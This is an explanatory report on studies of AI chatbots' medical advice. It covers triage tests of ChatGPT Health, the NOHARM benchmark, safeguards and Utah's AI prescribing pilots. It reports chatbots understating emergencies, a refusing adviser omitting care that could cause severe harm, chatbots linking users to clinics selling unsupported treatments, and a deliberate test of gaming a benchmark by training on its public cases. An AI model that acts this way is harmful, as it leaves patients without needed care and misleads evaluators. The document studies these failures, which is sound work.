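Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health in February 2026. They wrote 60 short patient descriptions, and three physicians set the correct urgency for each. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the team ran each description under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had insurance. Of the resulting 960 answers, those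 for emergencies rated the case as less urgent than it was 51.6% of the time, and those for cases that needed only home care rated it as more urgent than it was 64.8% of the time. ChatGPT Health's suicide-risk alerts appeared less reliably when users described a specific plan than in lower-risk cases.

The 51.6% has a much smaller base than 960 answers. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, went back to the released data. On the study's scale, A meant monitoring at home, B seeing a doctor within weeks, C within 24 to 48 hours and D going to the emergency department now. Only four vignettes had D as the sole correct answer:

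- 4 vignettes × 16 conditions = 64 answers
- 33 under-triaged answers ÷ 64 = 51.6%

Two of the four cases described an asthma attack, and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Of the 33 errors, 28 were in asthma cases and 5 in ketoacidosis cases, so ChatGPT Health understated the urgency of asthma in 88% of 32 answers and of ketoacidosis in 16% of 32. The calculation left out stroke and severe allergic reactions, which Ramaswamy said ChatGPT Health handled well.

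The headline figure depends heavily on whether D was the right answer for the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. If C had also counted as correct for asthma, the rate would have been 5 in 64, or 8%. A physician who reviewed the cases for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think D was the only defensible answer. Ramaswamy would presumably reply that ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation and still advised waiting, which is hard to defend.

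OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. The vignettes did come with exam-style instructions for the model to pick one of the four letters, use only the information in the message, ask no questions and state its confidence as a number.

### The replication

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested whether those instructions had caused the errors. They could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they used other leading models.

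In the first study, five models answered 17 newly written scenarios. Their accuracy was 63.6% with exam-style instructions and 70.1% when the same cases were written as ordinary messages from a patient. For the asthma scenario, the researchers kept the content fixed and changed only the form of the answer, running each version 25 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care when it had to pick a letter, but recommended it all 25 times when it could write freely. GPT-5.2 went from 4 to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

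An early version of the paper concluded from this that natural conversation rescues the models' performance. The team dropped that claim because of the second study, in which they gave six models the 60 original vignettes, without the 16 variations, in four formats. A physician checked that the rewritten messages kept the same facts and urgency.

| Question and answer format | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergencies |
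|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answered with a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording without the exam-style instructions, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style message, answered with a letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free text now did slightly worse overall and much worse on the emergencies, partly because of the scoring. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones (acids that build up in this illness) at once, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. The scale has no option between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours" (C). Two LLM judges, instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it, often scored this advice as C. Every under-triaged free-text answer on the four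 emergencies was scored C.

A physician rated 20 of 23 sampled replies as safe, but the sample is small. Advice that depends on a reading also leaves part of the decision to the patient, who has to take the reading and act on it. The Oxford participants often left a chatbot's correct suggestion out of their final answer, so some patients might not follow a plan with two conditions.

The replication supports half of OpenAI's objection. The format changed the result a great deal, but more natural messages did not make the models look safer. Each format produced fresh answers, so the design cannot separate a change in what the models advised from a change in how the judges scored it. On the same 60 unvaried vignettes, ChatGPT Health was 80.0% accurate, close to the other models, and under-triaged one of the four emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment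 is one where the model can ask questions and receive scripted answers. *CARE-Bench* takes a related approach, releasing the patient's information in stages to see whether the advice changes when it should.

### Why the published rates differ

The percentages from these studies are shares of different totals. Draelos and colleagues found that about 10% of all replies to everyday questions were unsafe, while the 51.6% for ChatGPT Health covers only emergencies. As an invented example, if 20 of every 1,000 health questions came from someone in an emergency and a chatbot under-triaged half of them, it would give 10 unsafe answers for that reason. That is 50% of the emergencies but 1% of all the questions, and both are legitimate ways to count.

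The wording of a test can raise or lower the error rate. Tiller's leading questions raised it, and a vignette that clearly lists every symptom probably lowers it, as the gap between the Oxford models' results and their users' results suggests. Changing only the answer format moved under-triage from 21% to 50% on identical messages. The age of the models also matters, since OpenAI had already replaced several of the tested models when the results came out. But newer models do not always have lower published rates. The 2026 test of ChatGPT Health gave a higher figure than the 2024 replies did, mainly because its question was harder.

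### Where newer models stand

The evidence on the chatbots that people were using in late 2026 is thin and doesn't support a single rate of unsafe advice. The models in the replication, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still gave triage advice outside the accepted range in roughly one answer in five. Over-triage was somewhat more common than under-triage in free text.

A study from November 2026, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, covers newer versions, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only their answers about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained something inaccurate or misleading, four from Gemini and four from Copilot. None was potentially harmful, but advice about a wrist injury is unlikely to be lethal, and 44 answers are too few to rule out a true rate of potentially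 harmful answers as high as about 7%.

In October 2026, Illingworth put the bromide patient's question to four chatbots in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*. None repeated the mistake, but Illingworth criticized the answers for what they left out. Omissions also made up most of the errors in NOHARM, a benchmark of AI medical advice.

Other researchers have begun to study real conversations, which Draelos and colleagues could not obtain. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines conversations with ChatGPT users in four countries of the Global South and uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to score each reply for likely harm, severity and safeguards. One of the researchers read a sample and traced all 128 conversations marked high-risk to a specific failure. This suggests that few of Gemini's high-risk ratings are false alarms, but it doesn't show how many dangerous replies Gemini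 missed.

Chatbots that cite web pages can also send people to businesses with a financial interest in the answer. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports on six chatbots' answers about stem cells for autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. Of the 5,025 links in those answers, 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments. The share was 53% for Llama, 24% for ChatGPT and 0.8% for Grok. A link to a clinic isn't unsafe advice in itself, but many of these clinics make unsupported claims, and a parent looking for help with a child's autism may take the link as an endorsement.

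## Safeguards: what has been proposed and what tests show

A filter that stops a chatbot from recommending something dangerous may also stop it from telling someone to go to hospital, so a fair test of a safeguard has to count omissions as well as bad recommendations. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that counts both. The results below come from tests the researchers ran between April and June 2026.

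### How NOHARM counts harm

The cases came from written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists about real patients. The team chose 100, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. For each case, eight LLMs suggested good and bad actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. After merging duplicates, the team had 4,249 actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9.

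| Rating | Physicians' judgement | What counts as an error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | Benefit outweighs harm | Leaving the action out (omission) | 7 mild, 8 moderate, 9 severe |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Neither | None |
| 1 to 3 | Harm outweighs benefit | Recommending the action (commission) | 3 mild, 2 moderate, 1 severe |

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. An LLM then compared each system's written advice with the list of actions. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (0.80 versus 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

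In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving her preventive drugs and then a slower infusion. The team gives Gemini's response as an example of a weaker answer.

Twenty LLMs and four retrieval-based clinical tools gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

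These percentages were calculated as if the doctor followed the advice exactly and added nothing. The grading was strict and often counted a step as missing when the reply only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without prompting. The cases were also puzzling outpatient problems described by doctors, so the rates don't apply to a patient at home with chest pain.

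The benchmark's main score, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's recommendations that the physicians rated appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that the system recommended. Severe errors count 24 times as much as mild ones.

- F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)
- With P = 0.9 and R = 0.5, F1 = 0.9 ÷ 1.4 = 0.64

A system that says little but is usually right therefore scores poorly. Nearly all the models had lower recall than precision.

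### Refusals and access to care

Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that recommended nothing. It had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher share than for any LLM they tested. Its only possible errors were omissions, so these were the cases in which all three physicians thought that leaving out some step could cause severe harm. A chatbot that refused every medical question would leave out the same steps.

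The harm a refusal does depends on what the person does next, so a good refusal would say where to get help. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that add-on filters stopped some unsafe answers but blocked crudely and were poor at directing people to safe alternatives.

Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that chatbots are often better than the alternatives because health care is hard to afford and to reach. He told Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, that their advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's. NOHARM supports the claim that it is better than nothing, at least for doctors' questions.

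But most people who can use a chatbot can also search the internet, and in the Oxford trial chatbot users did no better than people using their usual methods. Newer models may do better, but Wachter's argument is still stronger for people who would otherwise ignore a symptom than for those who would look it up or phone a nurse.

### Retrieval and checking by other models

A retrieval-based clinical tool looks up medical articles or guidelines and bases its answer on them, which should reduce invented facts and outdated advice. Watson for Oncology looked for articles only after it had produced an answer.

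In NOHARM, the four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error, and as a group they outscored the four best general LLMs. They also did better when researchers added irrelevant details to a case.

It isn't clear how much of this advantage comes from retrieval, because the study compared finished products, which also contain their makers' instructions to the model. When the NOHARM team added a prompt asking for complete advice, the general LLMs improved and the clinical tools got worse, probably because the tools already had carefully tuned instructions. The team did not check whether the tools' citations supported their advice. A 2026 Nature Medicine paper by Vishwanath and colleagues, which the team cites, reported the opposite ranking on medical benchmarks, with general-purpose LLMs ahead of specialised tools. Retrieval looks promising, but a hospital would need to test the product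 it planned to buy.

Another technical safeguard is to have models check each other's answers. This works only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two models each leave out an essential step in 20% of cases. If their omissions are unrelated, both will miss it in only 4% of cases, but if they always fail on the same cases, both will miss it in 20%.

Wu and colleagues tried having a model review its own answer, having a second model revise it, and having one model combine several independent answers. Some teams of models did no better than the best single model. Results depended most on whether a strong model made the final revision. Review by another model beat self-review by 2.6 percentage points on average, which suggests that the models' errors overlap heavily but not completely.

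Models can also score finished answers for harm. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) had five models rate 2,849 answers to medical exam and research questions and took the median score on each of seven kinds of harm. The panel flagged 13.4% of the answers to one set of US exam questions as critical. One of the five models had written the answers it was judging, and individual models had strong scoring tendencies. One model's scores for social harm were twice the panel's average. The paper cites earlier research in which LLM judges showed almost no agreement on absolute scores. NOHARM's grader was much more reliable, probably because it only had to match advice to a list of actions that physicians had already rated, but a model checking a live conversation has no such list.

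### Review by a clinician

Memorial Sloan Kettering's assurance about Watson relied on the treating physician having to make the decision. The NOHARM team tested what physicians do with an AI system's advice by having 101 generalists each write plans for six of the benchmark's cases. For two cases, the physicians could search the internet and consult reference works but not use AI. For two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for the other two they could use anything. The team scored the resulting 606 plans in the same way as the models' advice.

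Physicians' plans improved modestly when they had access to AI, but still scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone. The chat records suggest this was because physicians who used the chat window sent few messages, an average of 1.8 per case, and often left appropriate suggestions out of their plans. They also included appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had missed. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' and GPT-5.4's.

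That doesn't mean doctors should accept every recommendation, because they would then no longer be reviewing the advice. Doing so with Watson would have been dangerous. The study also can't show how often physicians would stop a harmful recommendation, such as bevacizumab for a bleeding patient, because the team did not plant errors for them to find. GPT-5.4 was also the strongest model available under the instructions used. Wu and colleagues warn that doctors may check less carefully when a system is usually right.

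The study had no patients, so it can't show whether AI help would have made anyone healthier. A higher score means a written plan contains more of what specialists considered appropriate. Some of the extra steps might make no difference to the patient, and a doctor may give advice during the appointment without writing it down.

### Staged release in Utah

Having a doctor check every piece of advice is safe but expensive. Staged release starts that way and reduces the checking as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026 the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot of AI prescriptions for acne in Utah. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients provide their medical details and upload photographs of their faces, and the software recommends a treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting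 price of $4.99 a month.

Acne-treatment software in Utah can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the cases that the software must block or pass to a clinician, including children, severe acne, and patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding. Limiting the software to skin treatments rules out the worst prescribing errors, because it cannot prescribe a dangerous pill. The exclusions are less certain to work, since they presumably depend on patients reporting a pregnancy or another condition.

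ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages differently from the state's page:

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah's FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| 2 | The software prescribes for 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions daily | Physicians review its decisions weekly |
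| 3 | A physician reviews a weekly sample | Auditors review at least 10% of prescriptions monthly |

The state's page partly describes such pilots in general, which may explain the differences. It also says that a pilot can leave the first stage only if physicians agree with the software at least 95% of the time and the software has not missed any case it should have blocked. A serious injury must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and every prescription then needs a physician's approval again.

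Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations before the launch. Like Watson's concordance figures, this doesn't show whether the rest were dangerous. Counting missed exclusions is more informative because each one is a specific safety failure. The number of patients is also small. If none of the first 100 patients suffers a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 600 patients without a serious injury, the upper limit would be about 0.5%, which may be acceptable for skin creams but would not be for chemotherapy.

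An earlier Utah pilot shows why the details of each stage matter. Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Under the original agreement, it could move beyond full physician review after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of 1.3 per drug. It could therefore have begun renewing some drugs on its own before a physician had checked any of their renewals. The state later required 250 prescriptions for each group of medications and removed two drugs from the list.

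In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that the state had not consulted it and argued that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years unless every refill required a fresh assessment. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state declined to suspend the pilot and said that Doctronic was "operating safely at the standard of care", according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

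*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the board, reports that clinicians agreed with the software as often as with each other and that most disagreements carried mild risk, but it gives no counts. These results don't fully address the board's concerns, because a clinician and the software can agree on a refill from the same record and both miss a side effect that an appointment would have revealed. The board has since formed a working group that reviews new proposals with the state.

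### Testing before release and after every change

In independent testing, someone other than the maker runs a system on a set of cases before the public uses it. Re-testing repeats this after each software change, and might have caught Tessa's diet advice after Cass added the generative feature. The argument for re-testing rests mainly on failures like Tessa's, because a benchmark can detect that advice has become worse but can't measure how many injuries testing prevented.

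A developer could inflate its model's NOHARM score by training it on published cases, so Wu and colleagues released only 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. To see how this kind of cheating would affect scores, they gave one model the answers to the public cases and trained another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems they evaluated showed this pattern.

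The team also wrote ten variants of each case, with wording changes that should not have affected the advice, and every model did worse on them. The replication of the ChatGPT Health test found that answer format can also change results substantially.

Testers should use the product that people actually use. When the team typed cases into clinical products by hand, the products scored lower than they had through automated access whenever both results were available. The two sets of tests took place at different times, which may explain some of the gap. One maker said its system was being updated and asked the team to repeat the test. A published score may therefore be out of date within weeks.

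Small tests can also miss a real decline in safety. If a system makes three severe errors in 100 cases before an update and six in 100 afterwards, the difference could easily be due to chance. Automated grading makes larger tests affordable, though physicians still have to write and rate the cases first.

Utah has made some of this compulsory. The state's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla requires all parties to approve in writing any changes to the pilot's methods and safety protocol. A change like Tessa's would probably need approval, but an update to the underlying model that didn't change the written protocol might not. The state also says independent auditors will examine the decisions and stress-test the safeguards.

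### Warnings and legal rules

Warnings are easy to add, and makers already use them. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who researches AI at Harvard Medical School, told Riddle that people should not use chatbots to triage emergencies, and that a good time to consult one is just before or after seeing a doctor. But many people ask a chatbot because they don't know whether they have an emergency. Rodman's advice also assumes an appointment, which the people Wachter has in mind may be unable to get.

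Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, argues for teaching the public how to use chatbots and asks whether Britain's National Health Service should help. People taught to describe when a pain started and where it is might report some of the symptoms that the Oxford participants left out, but someone in severe pain may not remember the lesson. A chatbot that asks the right questions would rely less on what the patient remembers to mention.

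Utah now requires some warnings by law. A 2024 act requires disclosure when someone is interacting with AI in a regulated occupation, and a 2025 act requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI. These rules make it harder to pass off a chatbot as a clinician, but they don't address bad advice from a chatbot that users know is a chatbot, which is the situation in most of the cases and studies since 2023.

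Liability gives makers a more direct reason to prevent injuries. OpenAI answered questions about the bromide poisoning by pointing to its terms. Utah's agreement with Nolla bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm caused by the software's output. The state also requires companies in its prescribing pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves.

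The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a federal law, excluded some software for health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device if the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. Watson would have had difficulty meeting that condition because it could not justify its recommendations. The exclusion does not cover software that advises patients directly.

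Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot leaves basic questions of federal law open, including whether the software is a medical device and, if so, whether the Food and Drug Administration needed to review it before launch. Utah says its agreements relax only state rules, which leaves Nolla responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs.
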